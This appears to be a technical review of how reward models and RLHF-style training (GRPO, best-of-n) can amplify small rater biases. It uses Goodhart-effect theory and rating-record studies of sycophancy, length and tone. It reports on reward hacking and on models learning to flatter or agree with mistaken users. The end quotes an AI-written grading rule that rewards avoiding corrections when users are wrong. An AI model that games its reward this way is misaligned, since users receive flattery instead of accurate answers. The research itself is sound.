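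Training suppresses the dangerous answers first, and the ordinary agreeing answers then have the advantage. In this example, the direction reverses at a tilt of about 0.1, and by a tilt of 10 the share of agreeing answers has grown from 50% to 98%. The mean gap is a guide to the effect of weak optimization, but a developer who optimizes hard also needs to compare the best-scoring answers in each group.

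Raters' choices may also not fit any single set of scores, for example if they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four possible answers in which the average log-odds favor agreement by 0.32, yet the best-fitting reward model scores agreement 0.07 lower. They also bound this discrepancy. If all the relevant probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, and the reward model's predictions for mixed pairs are off by 2 percentage points on average, the reward gap could be up to 0.22 smaller than the average log-odds. That is enough to cancel a 55% preference, but it is the worst case, and errors unrelated to agreement would shrink the gap far less.

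Raters may favor agreement with the user because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this preference is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, and that using separate raters would weaken it.

### Dividing by the group's spread

The widely used algorithm Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) adds a step that can magnify small bonuses. According to *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), GRPO and its variants have become standard in training language models. Their scores can come from automatic checkers, AI judges or reward models. For each prompt:

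1. The model writes a group of answers, often eight.
2. The reward model scores each one.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average from each score.
4. It divides the results by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Each quotient is that answer's advantage.
5. An update makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Larger advantages have more influence.

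A feature that adds 0.01 to an answer's score corresponds to raters choosing the feature 50.25% of the time. If four of eight equally good answers have it, their scores are 0.01 and the others' are 0, with an average of 0.005. Subtracting the average leaves +0.005 and −0.005, and dividing by the standard deviation, also 0.005, gives advantages of +1 and −1. A feature that added 1.00 or 100 would give the same advantages. If only one of the eight answers had the feature, its advantage would be +2.6 and the others would get −0.4.

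When the answers differ in quality, the same feature has little influence. In a group whose scores have a standard deviation of 1, the bonus of 0.01 adds only 0.01 to an answer's advantage. In the tied group, the same bonus creates a difference of 2, which is 200 times as large. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore makes near-equality in quality matter again, because the feature has the most influence on prompts where the answers are otherwise hard to tell apart.

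*f-GRPO and Beyond* (2026) proves that, with very large groups and no clipping, each round of training reweights the starting model by the exponential of β times the standardized score. The effective tilt is therefore β divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If all answers are equally good and a share p of them have the feature, that standard deviation is b × √(p(1 − p)), and the bonus b cancels out of the odds formula. With a tilt of 10 and a bonus of 0.01, ordinary KL-penalized training would raise the feature's share from 50% to 52.5%. Dividing by the standard deviation instead multiplies the odds by at least exp(20), or about 500 million, so nearly every answer has the feature.

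Vojnovic and Yun (2025) analyze GRPO's original KL penalty in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* and find that the resulting policy doesn't have the exponential form. They reach a similar conclusion about the division, however. For a question with two possible answers and very large groups, the final probability of the higher-scoring answer depends on the penalty's weight and the starting model, but not on how much higher it scores. With groups of two, the division preserves only which answer scored higher.

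Some evidence suggests that such calculations predict what trained models do. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) computes the outcome for a task with a bonus for diverse answers. In this task, the division shifts the final mix by up to 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1. Trained models with 9 billion parameters came within about 0.01 of the prediction.

### Noise, and an experiment without the division

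Exact ties are rare with a real reward model, because its errors give even equally good answers different scores. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write each score as true quality plus noise in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*. The variance of a group's scores is then roughly the variance of quality plus the variance of the noise. Dividing by the standard deviation does little harm when quality varies a lot, but when quality hardly varies, most of the standard deviation comes from noise, and the division enlarges that noise to the size of a real difference.

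Noise of this kind weakens the extreme result for ties. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, a feature worth 0.01 changes an answer's advantage by about 0.03 instead of 2. The feature can still spread, though more slowly, because a bonus for flattery pushes training in the same direction each time, while errors that favor different kinds of answer on different prompts tend to cancel over thousands of updates.

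To test the division, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 prompts from real conversations, with eight answers per prompt and scores from a reward model. Removing the division raised the model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of open-ended instructions, from 48.7% to 52.6%. On the creative-writing prompts of a second benchmark, Arena-Hard, the win rate rose from 61.1% to 68.1%, although the error ranges slightly overlap. The answers also became slightly more varied. The division made little difference on mathematics problems, where a program marks answers right or wrong without noise.

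This pattern fits the analysis of noise. It is weaker evidence about flattery or persuasive tone, because the researchers did not count either, and the benchmarks' judge, GPT-4o, may give higher scores to some of the same features as the reward model.

Image generation offers a clearer case of a feature taking over. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) observed that reward models gave similar images for the same prompt nearly identical scores, and that the division then magnified the small differences between them. They call these magnified differences an "illusory advantage". As training went on, scores kept rising while the images became unnaturally dark under one reward model and oversaturated under another. The drift shows that training favored what each reward model scored highly, but that could have caused some drift even without the division.

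### Ways to drop or change the division

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) compares three treatments of a group's standard deviation. GRPO divides by it. Dr. GRPO omits the division, so the advantages in the tied group above are only +0.005 and −0.005. DAPO keeps the division but discards groups whose standard deviation is zero, that is, groups in which every answer gets the same score. The tied group remains, because the feature worth 0.01 makes its standard deviation tiny but positive.

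Another option is to divide by the standard deviation of rewards across a whole batch of prompts. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) considered this in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* when training models to recommend films from Reddit replies. When the reward is the share of people who suggested a title, dividing within each group can give a title named by one person in 40 the same advantage as a title named by all 40. One of their runs with this reward and within-group division broke down after about 850 steps. But dividing within the group improved results in other runs, so they describe this equal treatment as a worst case.

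Developers can also skip prompts on which scores barely differ. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) train only on the prompts with the most varied rewards, after finding that updates from the least varied ones carry almost no useful signal. This would remove the near-tied groups, where a tiny bonus does the most damage. But it can still select prompts whose scores vary because of a large bonus for flattery rather than differences in quality.

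*Pref-GRPO* replaces each image's score with its win rate against the rest of the group. This helps with random errors in the scores but not necessarily with a consistent bonus. If the comparison model always picks the image with the feature when two images are otherwise equal, the four images with the feature beat the four without it. Dividing by the standard deviation of the win rates then gives advantages of +1 and −1 again.

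### Where real training departs from the ideal

The exponential formula gives the ideal policy, which training may never reach. If quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the ideal policy at a tilt of 10 writes answers that average 10 standard deviations better than the starting model's. The starting model would produce an answer that good about once in 10^23 draws. The ideal policy's KL divergence from the starting model would be about 50, of which the feature's rise from 50% to 88% accounts for only 0.3. A real run will stop far short of that quality. It could still come close to the 88%, because the starting model already writes flattering openings and can use one on almost any prompt, but the formula does not predict which change the model learns first.

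Training can only reinforce what the model writes. A feature present in 1% of answers appears in about 8% of groups of eight. A feature present in one answer in a million would probably never appear in a single pass through 10,000 prompts with eight answers each, although the ideal formula multiplies its odds by the same factor of 7.4. Limited exploration therefore protects against very rare features, at least until some other change in the model makes them more common.

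Clipping slows this growth by removing the incentive to change an answer's probability by more than a set fraction in one update. If the limit were 20% and applied directly to the feature's share, the share would take about 11 updates to grow from 1% to 7%. Clipping wouldn't stop the growth, because each new batch of answers starts from the probabilities that the last update left.

The ideal policy preserves variety among answers with equal scores, but a real model can only approximate that policy. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that such a model tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring answers when the KL penalty is weak. In the experiment by Li, Zhang and colleagues, standard GRPO cut the average number of meaningfully different answers per prompt from 5.3 to 2.1. Flattery can therefore become more common than the odds formula predicts if the surviving answers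 happen to be flattering, or disappear despite its bonus if they happen to be plain.

Developers may also train in several rounds, with the KL penalty in each round measuring only the distance from the previous round's model. The tilts then add up, as *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) notes for image generators. Two complete rounds at a tilt of 10 have the same ideal result as one round at 20, which raises the share of answers with the feature worth 0.20 from 50% to 98%.

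## Theory of selecting on a flawed measure: regressional and extremal Goodhart effects

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once policymakers use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Several mechanisms can cause this, and they lead to different predictions about small persuasive features.

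*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four variants. Regressional and extremal Goodhart require only selection by an imperfect measure, so they apply directly to best-of-n. Causal Goodhart requires someone to intervene in a way that breaks the link between the measure and the goal, as when a teacher coaches test-taking skills instead of the subject. Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent that exploits the measure for its own ends.

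### Selecting for error along with quality

In the simplest model of regressional Goodhart, the measure equals the goal plus independent, normally distributed noise. For AI answers, the score equals true quality plus error. An answer with a very high score probably has both high quality and a large positive error, so its quality is predictably lower than its score. It is still likely to be better than a random answer.

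Suppose a reward model scores 100 equally good answers with errors that have a standard deviation of 1. The winner's score will exceed its true quality by 2.5 on average, although the errors average zero across all 100. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. Someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worse than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. A related saying, that "tails come apart", means that two correlated measures often have different top scorers. For example, taller people tend to weigh more, but the tallest person in a city is rarely the heaviest.

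Manheim and Garrabrant point out that no inexact measure can avoid this effect, but it need not do harm. In the example, the winner is exactly as good as the other 99 answers, and its score would mislead only someone who took it literally.

### How much of a winning score comes from features

The same model can describe the combined effect of many small features. Let Q be an answer's true quality and B the total of its bonuses, both measured in score units from the pool's average. The score is S = Q + B. Assume Q and B are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations σ_Q and σ_B.

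For normal variables, the average of B at a given score is S multiplied by the covariance of B and S, divided by the variance of S. Because B is independent of Q, that covariance is σ_B², and the variance of S is σ_Q² + σ_B². Therefore

average B at score S = S × σ_B² / (σ_Q² + σ_B²)

Best-of-n selects only on S, so the formula applies to the winner at any n. The features' share of the winner's lead over the pool's average score is the feature variance divided by the total variance.

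The next table assumes a feature spread of 0.2, which four independent features would produce if each were worth 0.20 and appeared in half the answers. For three spreads of quality, it shows the features' share and the average true quality of the winner among 100 candidates.

| Spread of quality | Features' share of surplus | Winner's quality | Best quality in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 2.46 | 2.51 |
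| 0.2 | 50% | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 80% | 0.11 | 0.25 |

This is the regressional form of the argument that small features can decide which answer wins. The bonuses are the same in every row, but as quality becomes more uniform, they grow from a negligible part of the winning score to most of it. Their share grows quickly because the formula uses squares. Halving the spread of quality from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the features' share from 50% to 80%.

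The winner is still better than average in every row. The loss compared with the best available answer is 0.05 in the first row, 0.15 in the second and 0.14 in the third. With this feature spread, the average loss at n = 100 never exceeds about 0.15, whatever the spread of quality, because when quality varies much less than the features do, even the best answer is only slightly better than average.

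Ideal KL-penalized training splits the increase in the same way. Tilting a normal distribution by exp(βS) raises average quality by β × σ_Q² and the average bonus by β × σ_B², so the features' share of the increase again equals their share of the variance.

Random errors in the reward model also contribute to the winner's surplus. If quality and features each have a spread of 0.2 and random error has a spread of 0.4, quality and features each contribute a sixth of the surplus and random error contributes two thirds. Features can therefore contribute more than quality without being the main reason an answer wins.

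### When stronger selection stops raising quality

With normal errors, the winner's quality keeps rising with n, but other error distributions can stop or reverse the rise. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study the average true quality of answers that score above a threshold, as the threshold goes to infinity. They assume that error is independent of quality and get opposite results for light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors.

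If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and quality has no upper limit, average quality grows without limit. If the error has a heavy tail and quality's tail is sufficiently lighter, average quality returns to that of an unselected answer, which Kwa and colleagues call "catastrophic Goodhart".

The difference comes from the most likely explanation for an extreme score. A normal error that exceeds 4 standard deviations has less than a 1% chance of exceeding 5, so a very high score is much more likely to combine a fairly large error with fairly high quality than to come from an enormous error alone. But a Pareto error with exponent 3 that exceeds 100 has a 97% chance of exceeding 101. Because a still larger error is almost as likely, nearly every extreme score comes from a single huge error, and the answer that received it is of ordinary quality.

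A KL penalty does not solve this problem. Kwa and colleagues prove that if scores have a heavy tail under the starting model, some policy can reach any desired average score while its KL divergence from that model stays as close to zero as one likes. Suppose scores follow a Pareto distribution with exponent 3 and a minimum of 1. A policy whose answers score above 1,000 once in 1,000 tries raises the average score by about 1.5, at a KL divergence of about 0.013. A policy whose answers score above a million once in a million tries raises the average by the same amount, at a KL divergence of about 0.00003. If scores were normally distributed, a policy whose answers scored 1,000 standard deviations above average once in 1,000 tries would have a KL divergence of about 500.

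Squashing scores into a fixed range removes this loophole in training. It does nothing for best-of-n if it preserves the order of the scores.

### Three outcomes when quality has a ceiling

Many tasks limit how good an answer can be, and the result then depends on finer details of how errors are distributed. Gui and colleagues prove that three outcomes are possible when quality is bounded and error is independent of it. Which one occurs depends on how much less likely errors become, far out in the tail, with each additional unit of size.

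Suppose 10% of answers are correct, with a true quality of 1, and the rest are wrong, with a quality of 0. Let the rating errors have a standard deviation of 1.

When errors in the score are normally distributed, each additional unit of error is less likely than the last, so a higher score is always better evidence of a correct answer. An answer that scores 3 has a 57% chance of being correct, and one that scores 5 has a 91% chance. As n grows, the probability that best-of-n returns a correct answer approaches 100%, but slowly, because only about one answer in 300,000 scores above 5.

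With Laplace errors, which have an exponential tail, each further unit of error is less likely by the same factor. Beyond a certain point, a higher score gives no more information about quality, so the quality of the selected answers stops improving. In this example, selection raises the share of correct answers from 10% to 31%, and drawing more candidates doesn't raise it further.

When errors are heavy-tailed, each further unit of error lowers the probability by a smaller factor than the last. As n grows, the share of correct winners first rises and then falls back toward 10%. Gui and colleagues calculate the best n for Student-t errors, a standard heavy-tailed family whose tails get lighter as the degrees of freedom increase. When half the answers are correct, the best n is 11 with three degrees of freedom and 22 to 24 with five. Tripling the size of the errors mainly reduces the gain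 from selection and hardly changes the best n.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) had already proved the plateau and the return to average for quality spread uniformly between 0 and 1. It also derives a rough rule for power-law errors, which is that the selected fraction should not be smaller than the ratio of the error's spread to the quality's spread. Even if score and quality have a correlation of 0.99, this means keeping at least the top 14%, which is about as selective as picking the best of seven answers. A high correlation over the whole pool is therefore weak evidence that strong selection is safe. But if quality has a much heavier tail than the error, because a few answers are brilliant, the paper's theorems favor strong selection.

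Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 outputs of a small chat model, Llama 7B-chat, to see which case real reward models resemble. The scores were roughly normally distributed. The researchers also searched for text with extremely high scores. A policy that used the best result in 1% of its answers would have raised its average score by only about 0.02 units, at a KL divergence of 13. Light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed, and a stronger search might find higher scores.

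### Why a fixed bonus does not destroy quality

These theorems count against the stronger claim that letting small features decide the winner ruins the answers. A bonus of at most 0.20 has no long tail, so if the feature is harmless and independent of quality, stronger selection brings the winner close to the best available quality. This agrees with the earlier bound on lost quality.

Theorems by Kwa and colleagues predict that true quality should keep rising with harder optimization when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. The reward models they measured looked light-tailed, yet earlier experiments had found that hard optimization lowers true quality. The researchers suggest that the errors are not independent, because the properties that earn an answer undeserved score may also make it worse.

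### Wrong answers with more variable scores

Independence can fail when bad answers get more variable scores than good ones. A reward model may give similar scores to all correct solutions to a problem but widely varying scores to wrong ones, which range from obvious nonsense to text that looks excellent. Yano and colleagues often found this pattern in the scores of real reward models.

Suppose the scores of correct answers have an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and those of wrong answers have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.3. Correct answers win 73% of pairwise comparisons against wrong ones. But wrong answers have the wider spread, so they eventually win, as flattering answers did in the earlier example of unequal spreads. Yano and colleagues estimate when this happens by approximating the highest of n normal draws as √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the average:

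n ≈ exp( (difference in averages)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) )

With averages 1 apart and standard deviations 0.3 apart, the formula gives exp(5.56), or about 259.

The estimate is only a rough guide, as Yano and colleagues acknowledge. At n = 259, the approximation gives a highest draw of 3.3 standard deviations, but the true average is about 2.8. If half of all answers are correct, a direct calculation shows accuracy rising from 50% to a peak of about 71% near n = 15, so the decline starts much earlier than the formula suggests. Accuracy is still 64% at n = 259 and falls below the 50% expected from a random draw only after n passes 3,000, which is much later than the formula suggests.

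Gui and colleagues prove a general version for bounded quality and normal errors. If the spread of the errors is largest at one particular quality level, the winner's quality approaches that level as n grows. If that level is below average, strong selection does worse than choosing at random, even though every error distribution is light-tailed. This happens because, at a very high score s, the spread of the errors affects the log probability of that score in proportion to s², while quality affects it only in proportion to s.

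A small persuasive feature could create such a difference in spread. A correct proof may score equally well in any tone, while a wrong one scores high only if it is written persuasively. Variation in persuasiveness then widens the spread of scores only for wrong answers. But if it contributes a standard deviation of 0.2 to scores that already have a standard deviation of 1, the total rises only to about 1.02. If the average scores of correct and wrong answers differ by 1, Yano's formula then gives exp(1,275) draws, far too many to make in practice.

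The result is very different if the reward model barely separates right answers from wrong ones. With averages only 0.05 apart, the same small difference in spread gives a crossover at about n = 24. A slight advantage in persuasion matters most where good and bad answers score nearly the same. Nearly equal scores are more dangerous than nearly equal true quality, because the bad answer may still be much worse than the good one.

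Smaller errors on the best answers can also make selection worse. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Answers with quality between -1 and 1 get errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other answers are scored perfectly. A perfectly scored answer needs a quality of 10 to score 10, which happens about once in 10^23 draws. An answer in the middle range needs an error of at least 9, which happens a few times in a million, so nearly every answer that scores 10 comes from that range. If all answers had the larger errors, those scoring 10 would have an average quality of 2.

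El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that increasingly strong selection on a flawed measure can drive the average quality of what is selected toward minus infinity. In their example, the measure's errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of quality, but their tails get heavier as quality gets worse.

### When features and quality move together

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption in two cases. In the first, quality and error are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c. Far above the average, the expected quality of an answer is its score multiplied by

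(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

They prove that if quality varies more than error, this number is positive whatever their covariance, so selection keeps raising quality. They conclude that dependence between quality and error doesn't change the nature of the effect when both have light tails.

That conclusion depends on quality having the larger variance, which may not be true in the pools that the argument about small features concerns. Suppose quality has a spread of 0.1 and features a spread of 0.2, as in the last row of the earlier table, and the answers with the most features tend to be the worst, with a correlation of −0.8. The multiplier is then −1/3. On average, the highest-scoring of 100 answers is 0.11 lower in quality than a random answer, which is more than one standard deviation of quality. With these spreads, selection lowers quality whenever the correlation is below −0.5.

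Quality falls here without a heavy tail, partly because the answers are nearly equal in quality. A correlation this strong seems unlikely for opening compliments. It is easier to imagine for confident wording on questions where a good answer consists largely of the right caveats. A developer could also detect the problem without strong selection, because quality already falls at n = 2, whereas a test at n = 2 would look reassuring in the example with unequal spreads.

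The second case has a heavy-tailed error that tends to be larger when quality is lower. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that strong selection then drives average quality toward its minimum of zero. A lighter tail speeds up the decline, because a large error is then stronger evidence of a bad answer. If the density of the error falls as 1/x³, doubling the score threshold cuts average quality to a quarter, and if it falls as 1/x⁴, to an eighth.

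### Selection that reaches unfamiliar answers

Extremal Goodhart occurs when strong selection picks cases very unlike those in which people observed the link between the measure and the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two forms of it.

In the first case, which they call model insufficiency, the measure is a simplification that works only over the range of the data. Suppose the value of an answer with L hundred words is 0.5L − 0.05L², which rises up to 500 words and then falls. A developer collects comparisons of answers between 100 and 300 words long. A straight line with a slope of 0.3 fits the true values in that range to within 0.05, so a reward model that learned this line would pass any ordinary test. But it would score a 1,000-word answer 2.4 units above a 200-word answer, although the longer one is 0.8 units worse.

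The second form is a regime change, in which the relationship itself is different at extreme values. Their example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind is stronger than it can tolerate. Someone who had correctly learned how the readings relate to wind speed in ordinary winds would still misjudge storms.

Either form can remove the upper limit that makes a fixed bonus harmless. Comparison data may show that one compliment raises an answer's score by 0.20 without showing how ten would affect the answer's usefulness or raters' reactions. Raters might find ten compliments ridiculous, but a reward model that has seen only one or two per answer might still add 0.20 for each. Training would then favor answers that the raters themselves would reject. Persuasive features could also sway raters more as they become stronger. A slightly confident tone may change few judgments, while a polished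 and misleading case may convince most raters that a false claim is true.

A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes the same progression in training. At first, high reward correlates with real quality, but as optimization moves the model away from the data, the score comes to depend mostly on superficial signs of quality.

How quickly this happens depends on the method. In the pool where quality and features both have a spread of 0.2, the best of 100 answers has a feature total about 1.8 standard deviations above average. About one answer in 26 scores at least that high, so a large set of comparisons drawn from the same model would include many such answers. Reinforcement learning with a tilt of 20 moves the average feature total to 4 standard deviations, if the features come in degrees and the model can keep strengthening them. About one in 30,000 of the starting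 model's answers reaches that level. Repeated rounds of rejection sampling can go just as far, because each round starts from the previous winners. Extremal effects are therefore a greater concern in training than in a single use of best-of-n at moderate n.

### Telling the two effects apart

The core of the argument is regressional, because a modest ratings bonus for flattery or persuasion can change which ordinary answer wins, even if the bonus is exactly the size found in the comparison data. The claim that flattery or persuasion will grow to harmful amounts is extremal, because it concerns answers unlike those that raters compared.

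Unequal spreads of scores share features of both effects. They fit the definition of a change in regime, because a higher score is good evidence of quality at ordinary levels but bad evidence at extreme ones. However, the misleading answers come from the starting model's usual output, and a developer could discover the problem by having experts grade enough of the top-scoring answers.

The most direct way to tell the two effects apart is to predict the winners' quality from unselected answers, then have experts grade the winners. To make the prediction, a researcher has experts grade the true quality of the unselected answers and fits how it depends on the score and on the amount of each feature. In the pool with equal spreads of 0.2, the predicted quality for the best of 100 is 0.35 above average. A result near 0.35 would indicate a regressional effect, even if the winners were full of flattery.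 A much lower result would indicate an extremal effect, because the relationship found among ordinary answers did not hold at high scores.

For best-of-n, such a failure means that the fit did not extend to the highest-scoring answers in the pool, since the number of rivals an answer competed against does not change its quality. After training, the failure could also mean that the new model writes worse answers than the old one at the same score. Grading equal-scoring answers from both models would reveal this.

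A second test remeasures the feature's effect on raters' judgments, using pairs of optimized answers that differ only in the amount of flattery. If raters still add about 0.20 for each further compliment, the original bonus still applies. If they now add nothing or penalize the compliment, while the reward model still adds 0.20, the reward model has extrapolated wrongly, and adding the new comparisons to its training data should reduce the error. New comparisons would not remove a bonus that raters do give, because the reward model would be reproducing their preference.

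Passing these tests at one level of selection doesn't guarantee safety at a higher one. Gui and colleagues prove that measuring quality up to a given n can't rule out a fall at larger n. If a reward model gives wildly wrong scores to one answer in a million, average quality at n = 100 changes by at most 0.01% of the full range. But if those wrong scores have a heavy tail, the answers that receive them eventually make up nearly all the winners as n grows, and the whole benefit of selection disappears.

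## Records of human preferences: the size of single-judgment effects and what happened in deployment

The calculations so far have mostly used a bonus of 0.20, which corresponds to a 55% preference between equally good answers. Researchers have used stored records of people's choices, and pairs of answers that differ in one feature, to estimate how far real raters lean toward flattery, length or a confident tone.

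### Which features predict a rater's choice

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers. They took 15,000 comparisons and had GPT-4 judge each pair on 23 features, including which answer was more truthful, more empathetic, more persuasive, or closer to the user's beliefs and preferences. A feature φ counts as +1 if answer A has more of it, −1 if answer B does, and 0 if they are level. The researchers then fitted a weight α for each feature:

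P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the difference in scores built from weighted features, so each weight estimates a feature's bonus. The fitted formula correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices held out from fitting, compared with about 72% for a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data.

No single feature moved the chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. A shift from 50% to 56% corresponds to a bonus of 0.24. Matching the user's views was consistently among the strongest features, though in some checks an assertive, authoritative manner mattered more. Truthfulness also raised an answer's chance of winning.

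The estimate for matching the user's views could be too high as a measure of flattery, because the feature covers preferences as well as beliefs. When a user asks for vegetarian recipes, an answer that provides them matches the user's preferences and is better because it does.

The estimate could also be too low. The researchers used a statistical prior that pulls every weight toward zero, and they chose the strength that best predicted unseen choices. By a rough calculation, the pull is about 0.05 for a feature on which half the pairs differ, but about 0.27 for one on which only a tenth differ. A feature that seldom varies could therefore sway raters considerably and still get a small weight.

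### Length and tone on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena ranks AI models by the votes of visitors, who each enter a prompt and compare two anonymous answers. In *Does style matter?* (2024), its operators, then called LMSYS and later LMArena and Arena, added four features to the regression that produces the ratings: an answer's length and its numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. For each feature, they divided the difference between the two answers' counts by the sum of those counts, so that 20 extra words matter more in a short answer than in a long one. They then put the results on a common scale.

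Length had a coefficient of 0.249, so a model whose answer was one unit longer on the common scale would win 56% of the time against an equally strong model, equivalent to a lead of about 43 rating points. The coefficients for formatting were only 0.02 to 0.03. When the operators left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, presumably because answers with lists tend to be longer. The estimated effect of one feature therefore depends on which other features the regression includes.

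The adjustment dropped Grok-2-mini from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, and raised Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. The top model stayed first. A small bonus can cause a large change in rank when many models have similar ratings.

In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* examined tone, using a language model to sort answers into five categories from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, which would convert to a bonus of 0.56. That figure is a poor guide to the effect of tone, because recent models write more expressively than older ones and may also give better answers. In a regression controlling for each model's strength, length and formatting, the coefficients were 0.029 for a very positive tone and −0.026 for a neutral one. The coefficients are rescaled, so their difference isn't exactly the bonus for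 switching tone, but the association is clearly much weaker than the raw win rate suggests.

Very negative answers also beat neutral ones 54% of the time. Arena suggests that this comes from prompts such as "Roast me", where the user asked for a harsh answer. Even a superficial feature like tone can be part of an answer's true quality on some prompts.

Adjusting for length can also take credit away from a real improvement. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question on which a step-by-step explanation makes an answer both longer and better. Loading time is the clearest case of a feature with no bearing on the content. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival leaderboard whose rankings also adjust for it.

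Voters reward more than style. In a December 2025 draft on LMArena votes, the economist Caoui attributed 61% of the average user's welfare gain to improvements in the models' intelligence. For coding, the share was 71%.

### When agreement is deserved

Sharma and colleagues' feature does not distinguish agreeing with a correct user from agreeing with a mistaken one. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They used an AI grader to identify the claims in each user's message, judge whether each was valid, and score the answers from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). The grader's judgments of whether an answer agreed inappropriately matched human labels about 92% of the time on one set of examples and about 93% on another.

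The researchers applied it to three records of human choices:

- HH-RLHF, where crowdworkers judged answers as if they had written the requests themselves.
- Chatbot Arena, where visitors voted on answers to their own prompts.
- Community Alignment, where people in five countries chose among four answers. The researchers broke each choice into pairs.

They report how often the preferred answer was more agreeable than its rival, equally agreeable, or less agreeable. The last two columns of the table leave out the ties and convert the rest into a win rate and a bonus.

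| Record | More | Equal | Less | Win rate of the more agreeable answer | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% | 0.35 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% | 0.36 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% | 0.10 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues subtract the "less" share from the "more" share, get gaps of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and call the preference for agreement weak. But the gap depends on both how often two answers differ in agreeableness and how strongly raters react when they do. Only the strength of that reaction determines the bonus, and in two of the three records it is larger than the 0.20 used in the earlier examples.

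Ties also matter less in a large pool than in a pair. Suppose 30% of a model's answers to a prompt validate the user and 70% are neutral. Two random answers will be of the same type 58% of the time, but a pool of ten will contain at least one validating answer 97% of the time. Ties would protect against selection if they came mainly from prompts on which all of a model's answers are equally agreeable, but we can't tell from the published figures how common such prompts are.

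The researchers also report that in Community Alignment, the chosen answer was the single most agreeable of the four 5.3% of the time. This is hard to interpret without knowing how often one answer was more agreeable than the other three. If that happened in 20% of the sets, random choice would pick the most agreeable answer in 5% of all sets.

These bonuses don't isolate the effect of flattery, because the two answers in a Chatbot Arena vote usually come from different models, and the more agreeable model may also be the better one. Much of the agreement was also deserved. On valid factual claims, the gap was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 4 in Community Alignment.

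A narrower measure counts only pairs in which one answer agreed inappropriately and the other did not. The inappropriate answer won 58% of these pairs in HH-RLHF, 55% in Chatbot Arena and 50% in Community Alignment, which gives bonuses of 0.32, 0.21 and roughly zero. These pairs made up 13% to 20% of the comparisons.

Raters reacted more strongly to the opposite fault, wrongly challenging a valid claim. When only one answer did this, it won 26% of the time in Chatbot Arena, a penalty of about 1.05 in log-odds, and about 40% of the time in the other two records. Raters have good reason to mark such answers down, but a reward model may learn only that agreement tends to win. It would then also favor answers that agree with users who are wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but did not train reward models on the data to test it.

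There is also a large exception to their summary that the preference for validation is concentrated where agreement is often appropriate. On invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the gap in Chatbot Arena was 23.4 points. Whatever the number of ties, the more agreeable answer must have won at least 62% of the pairs that differed, so its bonus was at least 0.48. The gap on such claims was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Some of these categories may contain little more than 100 comparisons, which would give their gaps a margin of error of about 14 points either way.

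Some of the differences between the records probably come from who was judging. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people favor agreement more when they rate answers to their own prompts. Chatbot Arena voters rate answers to prompts they wrote, and may hold the mistaken belief themselves. The gap also varied with how open Chatbot Arena users seemed to disagreement. When their claims were valid, it was 21.8 points for users who seemed closed to disagreement and 13.4 for those who invited it. When users made invalid claims but invited disagreement, the gap was −3.5 points, meaning the less agreeable answer won slightly more often.

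Two other AI graders also found positive gaps in all three records. However, any two of the three graders agreed on which answer in a pair was more validating only 54% to 61% of the time. Random grading errors would make the measured preference smaller than the real one.

### AI judges that reward agreement

AI judges can add a bonus for agreement even if no person prefers it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. Nobody mentioned flattery, but its instructions for social harmony were to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

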